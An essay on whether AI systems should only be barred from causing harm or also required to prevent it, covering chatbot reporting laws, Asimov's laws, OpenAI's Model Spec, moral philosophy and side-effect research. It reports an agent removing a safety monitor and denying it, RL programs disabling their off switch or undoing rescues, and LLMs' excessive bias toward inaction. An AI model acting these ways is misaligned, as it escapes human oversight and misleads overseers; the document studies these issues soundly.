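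Existing laws offer a way to limit the surveillance. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but explicitly doesn't require them to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life, but it rules out a general obligation to monitor users. It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbots, because it was written for services that store and share what people post.

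A similar rule for chatbots could require a report when a human reviewer concludes, or clearly should have concluded on the evidence available, that a user poses a serious and credible danger to someone's life. It would cover cases like Tumbler Ridge if the flagged conversations were as alarming as the province claims. Companies wouldn't have to read every conversation, but threats that nobody reviews would go unreported, and the rule would need a minimum standard of monitoring to stop companies from laying off reviewers to avoid the duty. This limited duty seems justified, mainly because OpenAI and its competitors already read flagged conversations, so the added intrusion would be the report itself.

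### New legislation

Canada's government has proposed broader duties in *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, which had its first reading on 10 June. The bill would require operators of regulated chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to adopt measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations". Its drafters evidently saw the danger of turning a safety duty into a duty to search, since one section is headed "Proactive search of content not required".

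Operators would also have to publish any protocols they have for reporting serious risks to the police, and how often they use them, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. This would be useful whatever the courts decide, because outsiders currently can't tell how many people AI companies report, let alone how many of those reports were mistaken.

The bill isn't yet law. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) describes giving evidence to the House of Commons heritage committee in early December. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Critics point to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties backed by fines of this size threaten users' privacy and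 make companies intermediaries between users and the police. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service, but doesn't require a warning to anyone a user might attack. The federal Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't require communications providers to give the authorities information in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

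### A company's duty and a model's own action

None of these proposals would require ChatGPT to call the police. In June 2025 a program flagged the account, human reviewers read the conversations, and OpenAI decided what to do. The lawsuits concern that decision. A court can order OpenAI to pay damages and can question the people who made the decision, but it can do neither with a language model, which has no legal personality.

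Keeping the decision with people also has practical advantages. Reviewers can look at several conversations together, consult a psychiatrist and check whether a threat names a real school. A model in the middle of one conversation may have only what the user has typed to go on, and if it misjudges a certain kind of story, it may make the same mistake with thousands of users at once. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to report users to outsiders on their own initiative, but the law could still require OpenAI itself to make reports without conflicting with those rules.

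Asimov's First Law puts the duty to prevent harm on the machine. If ChatGPT followed the inaction clause and believed that a user was about to attack a school, it would have to try to raise the alarm, even if OpenAI had ordered it to leave the decision to its reviewers.

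## The case for only forbidding machines to cause harm

A company that wants people to decide when to raise the alarm can leave the inaction clause out of its machines' rules. The machines' only firm rule about harm is then not to cause it. Preventing harm becomes a job for people, or for a machine that somebody has told to do it.

In "Little Lost Robot", the staff at Hyper Base wanted robots that were forbidden only to cause harm, because the ordinary ones kept dragging technicians out of harmless radiation. The Modified First Law reads "No robot may harm a human being", without the clause about inaction. The Second Law still makes the robot obey, so a technician can order it to pull him out after twenty minutes. A parent can likewise order a household robot to watch a child in the bath and lift her out if she slips. The weakness is that somebody has to foresee the danger or be there to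 give the order.

Asimov's story presents the design as dangerous. Susan Calvin wants the modified robots destroyed because she believes that robots resent taking orders from weaker beings and that only the First Law keeps them obedient. She turns out to be right. The missing robot, which an angry member of staff had told to go and lose itself, attacks her when she identifies it. But this ending depends on the psychology Asimov invented for his robots, so it is poor evidence against the design.

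The American novelist Roger MacBride Allen returned to the idea in *Caliban* (1993), the first of three novels set in Asimov's universe. In it, the roboticist Fredda Leving builds "New Law" robots, whose First Law also lacks the inaction clause. She omits it because robots on her planet protect people from so many small risks that people have stopped doing much for themselves. Leving also replaces obedience with cooperation and adds a Fourth Law that lets a robot do as it likes within the other three. A New Law robot may therefore rescue a drowning man, but no law requires it to unless somebody asks for its help.

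### Nozick's side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of rules like the Modified First Law in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he introduced the term "side constraint". He contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people should minimise the total number of rights violations.

When a mob is rampaging through a town because of a crime, punishing an innocent man might calm it and prevent many worse violations of rights. A utilitarian of rights, who wants to minimize the total violations, would punish him, while someone who accepts a side constraint against violating rights would refuse.

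If violating rights is so bad, refusing to commit one violation to prevent ten can look irrational. Nozick replied that when people accept a smaller pain to avoid a larger one, as they do at the dentist, the same person suffers and benefits. When one person suffers for the sake of others, there is no larger being whose life goes better overall, only separate people, one of whom has been used for the rest. Nozick based this argument on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means.

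Nozick's argument supports only half of the Modified First Law. It explains why a robot shouldn't injure one person to help others, and because it rests on the victim's status, it applies whether a robot or a human causes the injury. But Nozick rejected enforced duties to help for a different reason. He held that the state may not force some citizens to aid others, which protects the helper's liberty. A household robot has no liberty to protect, although its owner may object to lending it out. Nothing in Nozick's theory makes it wrong to build a robot that rescues people by permissible means.

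Nozick also left two gaps that matter for machines. He declined to settle whether side constraints are absolute or can be broken to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". He also admitted that risk is a problem, because nearly everything people do carries some small chance of violating somebody's rights. He suggested allowing some risky activities if people compensate those they hurt.

### The prohibitions in OpenAI's Model Spec

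The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, is the nearest thing to this design in current use. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz saw a clear likeness to Asimov's Laws in the first version, released in May 2024. Both rank their rules by priority, but OpenAI's ranking depends mainly on who gave the instruction. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the instructions of developers who build on its models, and those of users.

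In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) describes the root rules as "mostly prohibitive". They require models to avoid acts that could contribute to a catastrophe, physically harm people, break the law or undermine the order of priority. If two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction". The February version (OpenAI, 2025) used the same tie-breaker.

Asimov's Third Law has no equivalent here. A section headed "No other objectives", which dates from September 2025 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, forbids models to pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown or accumulate resources. The inaction clause would work against this rule by giving a robot a reason to stay on, since it can't rescue anyone while it is switched off.

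The same section forbids models to enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. OpenAI leaves that to its human reviewers. Models may not make smaller interventions either. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague on its own. It may consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but it may not pursue that aim directly unless somebody explicitly tells it to.

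OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. This is a good argument against giving a model a general mission to improve the world, but a much weaker one against a duty to rescue, since hardly anyone disputes that a drowning child should be saved.

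A model that is only forbidden to cause harm is also harder to control with threats than one that must prevent harm. OpenAI tells its models not to let a user's claim that "1000s of people will die" change how they interpret higher-ranking rules. The drawback is that an honest person with a real emergency may send the same message.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions. This is a narrower aim than reducing the amount of harm in the world.

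In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found OpenAI's red lines unchanged and the order of priority fundamentally the same. But the rule about controlling side effects has moved from root level to user level, so users can now override it. He regrets the move, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do.

The new version does call for models to take more initiative. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes limits this initiative. A model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision.

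Writing a prohibition down doesn't ensure that a model obeys it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin adds that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### The duty to warn

OpenAI gives its models some responsibility for preventing harm. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec has a root rule that a model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm when it identifies a dangerous situation. OpenAI illustrates the rule with short examples, several of which involve a live video call.

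| Situation | What the model should do | What would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user is working under scaffolding that looks about to fall | Say that it looks unsteady | No example given |
| The user walks away from a pan on a lit stove | Stay silent | Warn about the unattended pan |
| Black smoke later rises from the pan | Warn about the smoke | Stay silent |
| A user at home reports a stranger lingering outside late at night | Advise calling the emergency services | Contact the police for the user |
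| A user smells a strong gas leak | Suggest leaving and calling the gas company or emergency services | Give detailed instructions, such as unplugging the stove and trying the valve in the basement |

The Spec is not a pure example of the view, because the Modified First Law would let the model watch the scaffolding fall and say nothing. But the duty the Spec adds is small, since the model has to act only on a danger it has already noticed, and it does so by speaking up.

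The unattended pan is the most debatable example. OpenAI's principle is that in unclear cases a model should wait until there are enough signs of imminent danger, and people would soon switch off a video assistant that nagged them whenever they left the room. But the US National Fire Protection Association lists unattended cooking as the leading cause of home cooking fires. By the time a pan gives off black smoke, its owner may have very little time, and a friend in the kitchen would probably have spoken up sooner.

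The gas leak example shows how a ban on causing harm can weaken advice meant to prevent it. Some of the rejected advice is dangerous, since unplugging an appliance can make a spark. But the approved reply says only that the user "might consider leaving the area immediately" and adds that the model isn't a trained professional. Gas companies tell people plainly to get out and phone from outside. The rule combines the duty to prevent harm with a warning against advice that could injure someone if it were wrong, and here the warning has made the reply too hesitant.

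The police example is easier to defend. The user is awake and can make the call herself, so a model that called for her would take the decision away from her and save little time. OpenAI asks somewhat more of its models when the user is a teenager. Under principles it added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, a model that detects a credible risk should prioritize prevention and early intervention, and should encourage the user to involve parents or other trusted adults, though the teenager is still expected to contact them.

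### The paralysis argument

A ban on causing harm looks easy to obey. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that a strict one would forbid almost everything. Their target is the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. They regard the conclusion as absurd, and offer it as a problem for that view. With a drive to the shops as the example, the argument runs roughly as follows:

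1. The drive slightly changes the timing of other people's days, by holding up some drivers and letting others go ahead.
2. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny change in timing means that a different sperm reaches the egg, so they have a different child.
3. That child will go on to change the timing of many other people's days. After enough generations, the population will consist largely of people who wouldn't otherwise have existed.
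4. Some of them will cause fatal crashes or pass on fatal infections. Those particular deaths wouldn't have happened without the drive, so the driver has helped to cause them.
5. The drive also prevents other deaths, probably about as many. But if causing a death is worse than preventing one is good, the two don't cancel out.
6. A pint of milk can't make up the difference, so the driver should have stayed at home. The same goes for nearly everything else she might do.

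A rough calculation makes the second step less far-fetched. A person who has two children in an 80-year life conceives a child on about one day in 14,600. If each drive disturbs the day of 100 such people, and any disturbance is enough to change which child they have, a driver can expect to change one conception in every 146 trips. Someone who drives to the shops twice a week can expect to change one in under a year and a half.

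The fifth step can be written as a sum. Suppose the drive causes *n* deaths and prevents *n* others, each death caused counts *k* times as much as a death prevented, and the milk is worth *b*. The value of the drive is then

*b* + *n* − *kn* = *b* − (*k* − 1)*n*

If *k* is 2 and *n* is 100, the milk would have to be worth 100 lives. A strict ban makes *k* infinitely large, so a single death is enough.

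Many people seem to reason this way in simpler cases. Imagine a die that kills a healthy stranger if it lands on one and cures a dying stranger if it lands on six. Rolling it leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged, but most people would think it wrong to roll it if they were paid a pound to do so.

Staying at home also changes the future, and just as many people may die as a result. But on the view Mogensen and MacAskill attack, a person who stays at home merely allows those deaths. So the argument applies to the Modified First Law in a way that it doesn't apply to the full one. If a robot gave causing and allowing deaths equal weight, *k* would be 1, the deaths would cancel out, and it could go and buy the milk. A robot that followed the exact wording of the full First Law would still break it whether it went or stayed.

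It is harder for a chatbot than for a shopper to avoid causing harm, because a chatbot changes the timing of hundreds of millions of people's days. OpenAI lists among possible side effects that even generating text can use up a user's time and money. A sufficiently strict ban on causing harm would therefore prevent ChatGPT from ever answering anyone.

### Replies to the paralysis argument

An obvious reply is that the driver didn't kill anybody. If a drunk man born in 2090 runs someone over, he is responsible, not the woman who drove to buy milk decades before his birth. This reply covers murders and drunk driving, but many of the deaths will involve no wrongdoing at all, such as deaths from infections that nobody knew they had.

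Lawyers would call the deaths unforeseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his hands. It contained fireworks, and the explosion brought down some scales on a woman standing well away from him on the platform. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her nothing, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. OpenAI's new wording refers to "foreseeable consequences", which limits a model's duty in a similar way.

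But a driver who has read the paralysis argument can foresee that her drive will lead to deaths, though she doesn't know whose. She could answer that she has no reason to expect more deaths if she goes than if she stays. That is true, but it compares total deaths, and a side constraint is supposed to hold even when the totals are equal.

A better reply considers each person's risk. The drive is as likely to save any given person from an early death as to cause it, so it makes nobody's prospects worse, and nobody could reasonably have objected beforehand. It also can't have raised the risk to people who will exist only because of it. Rolling the die is different because it takes a chance of life from healthy people and gives it to dying ones. This reply does allow someone to roll a die that is equally likely to kill or save each person. That is uncomfortable, but far less so than having to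 stay indoors for life.

Mogensen and MacAskill instead suggest accepting, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, focused on the distant future. An act's expected long-run benefits, if large enough, can then outweigh the harm it causes along the way. Whatever its merits for people, this answer would defeat the purpose of a machine that only has prohibitions. Its designers left out the inaction clause to avoid giving it an unlimited duty, but it would then have a duty to improve the whole of the future.

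A designer therefore needs the risk-based reply, which narrows the ban from causing any harm to foreseeably making someone's prospects worse. Most working rules are already narrower than Asimov's wording. OpenAI's summary of its root rules, for instance, mentions "direct physical harm".

### Standing by at a disaster

If machines are only forbidden to cause harm, they don't have to save people, even when they easily could. Suppose a robot is cleaning the floors of a chemical works when it detects gas. Somebody has left a valve open, and the gas is spreading towards the room where the night shift is eating. The robot could close the valve in two seconds, but the Modified First Law doesn't require it to.

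Defenders of the Modified First Law would say that a chemical works should have gas alarms and a person in charge of valves, and that a floor cleaner which closes valves on its own will one day close the wrong one and burst a pipe. Both points are reasonable, but they are only reasons for the robot not to touch the valve. It could sound an alarm instead and let people decide what to do. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a wrongly closed valve may kill someone, so OpenAI's duty to warn is a better minimum than the Modified First Law.

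A warning is useless if the night shift is already unconscious. Two root rules in OpenAI's October 2025 rules apply here. Under one, a model should try to prevent imminent harm. Under the other, it must keep strictly to the scope of action agreed with the user, with no exceptions even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If these rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which would leave the valve open.

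OpenAI wrote the rules mainly for chatbots and software agents, so it would be unfair to make too much of this. The rules also offer a remedy by letting a product's design set its scope. The robot's manufacturer could permit it in advance to close certain valves if it detects gas and nobody answers. This is prevention by specific instruction, as the view recommends, and it will work for the emergencies the manufacturer thinks of.

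For the others, a designer could answer the question Nozick left open by letting the model exceed its scope when enough lives are at stake. But then anyone who can convince the model that thousands will die can get it to break its limits. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) includes a slow chain of command and a compromised human authority among the situations in which deference to people may fail. These call for different remedies, because a machine might take a small, reversible step while it waits for people who are merely slow, but waiting for instructions is itself dangerous if an impostor has taken their place.

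### When inaction is dangerous

Defaulting to inaction makes most sense for a chatbot, because a user who gets no answer is usually no worse off than before she asked. A machine that is already doing something may not be able to stop without making things worse. Railway engineers design signals to turn red when they fail, since a stopped train is normally safe, but the pilot of an airliner can't stop in mid-air. An AI agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them missing from both the old system and the new one.

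OpenAI's rules for agents deal with part of this problem. Before taking an irreversible step, a model should try to limit the damage that would follow if its plan failed or somebody suddenly shut it down, for example by making a backup or doing a trial run. A machine that can't make stopping safe in advance, such as a ventilator, needs a positive duty to carry on until somebody takes over.

Makers of driverless cars have had to decide what counts as inaction on a public road. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car made by Cruise. The car ran over her and stopped. It then followed a routine for getting out of traffic and pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after similar crashes.

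A machine can also cause trouble by staying still. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to congestion on streets that emergency vehicles also needed.

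## Whether causing harm and allowing it differ for a machine

A rule that only forbids machines to cause harm needs a distinction between causing harm and allowing it, and a reason to think the distinction matters. Rachels used his two bathroom cases to argue that it doesn't. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, asks how anyone could settle whether it matters before they are clear about what the distinction is.

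### Foot, Quinn and Woollard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two counterexamples to the simplest idea, that people cause harm by acting and allow it by staying still. An actor who doesn't turn up for a performance spoils it by staying at home. A benefactor who phones her lawyer to cancel a payment may let a starving child die, although she has acted.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, an agent does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by failing to stop the sequence, or by removing something that would have stopped it. For example, a robot does harm if it opens a gas tap and allows harm if it rolls past a tap that is already open.

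Foot's account has trouble with cases in which someone removes a barrier to harm. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net beneath him, but an enemy pulls it away. On Foot's account, the enemy seems merely to allow the death, because he has only removed something that would have stopped the fall, but most people would say he killed the man.

The philosopher Warren Quinn avoided this problem in 1989 by asking what the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was. The agent did the harm if that contribution was an action, such as pulling away a net, and allowed it if the contribution was a failure to act. Quinn also counted the actions of objects that serve the agent's purposes. In his test case, a man riding a train to save some drowning people sees someone tied to the track. He could stop the train but doesn't, because he wants to reach the water. Quinn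 says he kills the person on the track, since the train is taking him where he wants to go. If he had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded someone else doing so, he would only have let the person die. For a driverless train, the verdict would depend on why the software didn't brake, and its engineers may not be able to find out.

Fiona Woollard (2015) builds on Foot's idea of sequences by also considering what belongs to whom. In her account, an agent does harm if an unbroken chain of events, such as a push and a fall, links the agent's behaviour to the victim's body or belongings. The absence of a barrier is usually just a background condition, but it becomes part of the chain if the barrier belonged to the victim, as a net put up for a falling man plausibly does.

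Woollard's account differs from Quinn's in a case about an accountant who, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10 per cent of a client's income to save people in a poor village. The client phones to stop him. Because the call is an action, Quinn's account seems to imply that she kills the villagers. On Woollard's account, she merely allows them to die, because the money is hers. Woollard's description seems better, although a review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that her theory still misses some clear cases of doing harm.

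### Kagan's attack

In 1989 Kagan argued that attempts to define the distinction between causing harm and allowing it keep failing. One natural test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. If a man pushes someone's head under water, the victim would have lived without him, whereas a drowning swimmer he fails to rescue would have drowned anyway.

Kagan's counterexample is a king whose younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs for food. The king refuses, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king has plainly let him die, not killed him. Another version of the test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. This version removes the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, because a drowned swimmer whom someone could have saved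 would also have lived if that person had reacted differently.

Foot and Woollard can reply that they never relied on such a test. The king didn't start his brother's starvation or keep it going, so he allowed it, whatever would have happened in a world without him. This answers Kagan's example but not his deeper challenge, which is to find an account that both fits people's judgements and shows why the difference matters.

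In a case of Kamm's that bears on the second part, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a side track where five others are standing. If killing and letting die were equally bad, either choice would be acceptable. Yet nearly everyone thinks she must not divert the trolley. A critic can dismiss this as the very intuition in dispute, but it is widely shared.

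Asimov eventually gave his robots a similar tie-breaker. The First Law doesn't rank its ban on injuring people against its inaction clause, but Clarke quotes a passage that does, citing *The Robots of Dawn* (1983): "Harm through an active deed outweighs, in general, harm through passivity". The rule applies only when other things are roughly equal, so it gives active harm extra weight without forbidding it. If a robot counted a death it caused as one and a half deaths (an invented figure), it would not divert a trolley from five people onto four, because four would count as six. It would still divert the trolley onto three, which a side constraint would forbid.

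### Whether the reasons apply to machines

Foot and Quinn both think the distinction between causing harm and allowing it matters because rights against interference are stronger than rights to help. Quinn argues that if other people could destroy someone's body whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community and not to him.

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain what is special about rights against interference. The same argument would equally let people give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard tries to provide the missing explanation. She says that for a body to be truly someone's own, the person needs protection both from others who would harm it and from others who would demand its use. She concludes that people must not do harm but may sometimes allow it.

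Only half of Woollard's argument carries over to a robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm noted in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, but that reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to something without experiences. A person therefore has the same claim not to be injured by a robot as by anyone else. But the robot has no body of its own to protect from other people's demands, so the argument doesn't permit it to let harm happen.

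The distinction between causing harm and allowing it supports a ban on causing harm, but it doesn't support removing every duty to help. It is also hard to apply until engineers know which of a machine's failures count as causing harm.

### What counts as inaction for a running system

In 1977 the philosopher Alan Donagan suggested asking what would have happened if the agent had not intervened in the course of nature, for example because she was asleep. "Doing nothing" could mean at least three things for a system that runs continuously, so this question can be hard to answer even though most machines have an off switch.

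| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Autopilot partway through a turn | Power-grid controller as evening demand rises |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Nobody is steering unless a pilot takes over | Power stations' own regulators slow the fall in frequency but don't restore it |
| Repeating the last command | The aircraft keeps circling | Output stays flat while demand rises |
| Carrying on with the usual task | The aircraft levels out on its planned course | Output rises to match demand |

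Staying still can also be a way of doing harm. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. She will suffocate if he keeps still, but any movement he makes will let her breathe.

Bennett's definition works badly for a controller, though. Roughly, he held that an agent brings about a result if most of the agent's alternatives would have avoided it. Suppose a grid controller can choose among a thousand settings and only ten keep the lights on. Almost any setting leads to a blackout, so by Bennett's definition the controller merely allows one, even if it shuts down every power station.

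Foot's absent actor is a better model. His staying at home spoils the play because the rest of the company has planned around him. Likewise, passengers and pilots rely on an autopilot to steer, so if it stops without warning and the aircraft crashes, it has helped to cause the crash. If the autopilot's cameras pick up a forest fire below and it reports nothing, it has only allowed the fire to spread, unless somebody gave it the job of looking for fires.

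This makes the distinction between causing and allowing harm depend on the machine's job, so a manufacturer could escape responsibility by defining that job narrowly. Woollard argued in 2023 that how the distinction applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that people haven't yet established. Even a machine with a clearly defined job may have no harmless option. Scheutz and Malle describe a self-driving car that must hit a pedestrian, endanger its own driver or swerve into oncoming traffic.

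### Penalties for side effects

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to stop machines from causing unnecessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

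total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures the distance between the actual world and a baseline world, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for that distance. The penalty should make a robot walk round a vase instead of knocking it over, but still let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

One obvious baseline is the world as it was when the program started. The DeepMind team tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The program's only task is to reach a certain square, and the sushi isn't in its way. But the penalty counts any irreversible change, whoever makes it, and eating the sushi is irreversible. The program therefore takes the dish off the belt, and the customer goes hungry. The penalty resembles the inaction clause, except that it leads the program to prevent change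 rather than harm.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the program had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the program has no reason to interfere. This baseline is closer to the Modified First Law, but it can penalize the program for preventing damage. In a second test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the program earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so once the program has saved it, the real world differs from the baseline and the program may be penalized at every step.

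Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step (an invented figure) and the program saves the vase with 17 steps left. It finishes with 33 points if it then leaves the vase alone, but with 48 if it waits two steps and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Some versions of the penalty did produce this behaviour, which the researchers call offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the real world with what would have happened if the program had skipped only its latest action. After the rescue, the safe vase is part of the baseline. The program is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it, so it has no incentive to undo its work.

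| Baseline | The sushi | The vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the customer | Saves it |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves it alone | Saves it, but may put it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Saves it |

In the experiments, desired behaviour scored 1 and unwanted behaviour scored 0, averaged over 20 runs. On the sushi test, the two more sophisticated distance measures scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, while every measure scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. On the vase test, every penalty with the stepwise baseline performed well. But a program with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 on the two tests, so they mainly show that a badly chosen penalty can make behaviour worse.

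The distance itself needed care too. A simple measure asks only whether the program could still get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead used relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the program can reach every possible state *s*:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*), 0)

*N* is the number of states, and *R* is close to 1 for a state the program can reach quickly and 0 for one it can't reach at all. If the world consisted of ten vases, each whole or broken, breaking one would put half of the 1,024 possible states out of reach and score 0.5. Breaking all ten would score 0.999. This is an improvement, though the first vase adds about as much to the score as the other nine together.

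Delayed effects are also a problem for the stepwise baseline. Putting a vase on the belt does no immediate damage, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The researchers therefore compare two imagined futures, one in which the program acts and then does nothing more, and one in which it skips the action and also does nothing afterward.

In Calvin's example of the falling weight, this penalizes the robot as soon as it lets go, because the weight will hit the man if the robot then does nothing. The penalty applies whether or not the robot could catch the weight or plans to. But the paper defines doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off for that step. If the robot's hand opens when the power goes off, the weight also falls in the baseline world, so the robot gets no penalty for letting go.

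The stepwise penalty also does not require a robot to remove dangers it has already created. Once the robot has dropped the weight, it has already incurred the penalty for doing so, and standing by adds no further penalty. A case from the philosopher Jason Hanna suggests this is a mistake. A woman who put poison in a teapot this morning can either warn the man who is about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Hanna thinks she must warn him, although people should normally save five before one. Having created the danger seems to give her a stronger duty to avert it, which fits the smaller duty to avert one's own dangers.

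The researchers themselves raise a problem with using inaction as the baseline. If a car on a winding road did nothing at any moment, it would crash. The car would therefore get no penalty for spilling coffee inside, since the crash would have spilt it anyway. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but engineers would have to define something like it for every task. In another test, some penalties with the inaction baseline also let the program disable its own off switch, because they counted only lost options and staying on loses none.

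Alexander Turner's group later used a different measure, comparing how well a program could pursue a range of other goals from each state. In 2020 the group tested it in SafeLife, a larger simulation, where it reduced many side effects. That year Krakovna's group rewarded programs for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, but again needed a default course of action, such as doing nothing, to stop the programs from interfering with others. Language-model agents usually work in settings far too complicated for a list of every state. OpenAI gives its models written instructions to limit side effects and to default to inaction when its top rules conflict, but the models have to judge what counts as inaction.

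### Blame for robots that act or fail to act

People seem to expect intervention more from robots than from other people. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, tested this with a version of the trolley problem in two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a repairman or a repair robot in a mine who sees a runaway train carrying four miners. Switching the train to another track would save the four but kill one miner working there. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to switch the train, and they blamed it more than him for not doing so.

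In three further studies, Malle and Scheutz (*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*) found that people blamed a human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. When the researchers showed pictures, this reversal appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one.

The pattern has limits. In 2014 the same two researchers used a scenario in which the agent could save the group only by using one person as a means, and people judged acting to be worse than doing nothing, whether the agent was a robot or a human. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three studies with a military dilemma and found that people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents but blamed them to different degrees.

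*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a larger project with more than 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. That would explain the judgments about the mine, where doing nothing leads to three more deaths. It would also suggest that people want robots to follow something like the inaction clause, and sometimes put it above the ban on injuring anyone.

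### Omission bias in language models

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Psychologists have documented it in people since around 1990. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger bias in chatbots than in people. In their first study, they gave 13 moral dilemmas, on topics including assisted suicide and whistleblowing, to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models favoured inaction more than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

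A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice could be expressed as "yes" or "no". Most models tended to answer "no", so a change of wording could reverse their advice, but people did not show this tendency. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

These biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but the version without this training did not. The training rewards answers that people like. If people also blame robots for standing by, companies may have trained their chatbots to be more passive than the public wants robots to be.

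A larger test followed in October 2026. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering by killing it. In the first version, the friend will act only if told to, and the model must say whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he will kill it unless someone stops him, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, which the researchers count as omission bias.

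| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
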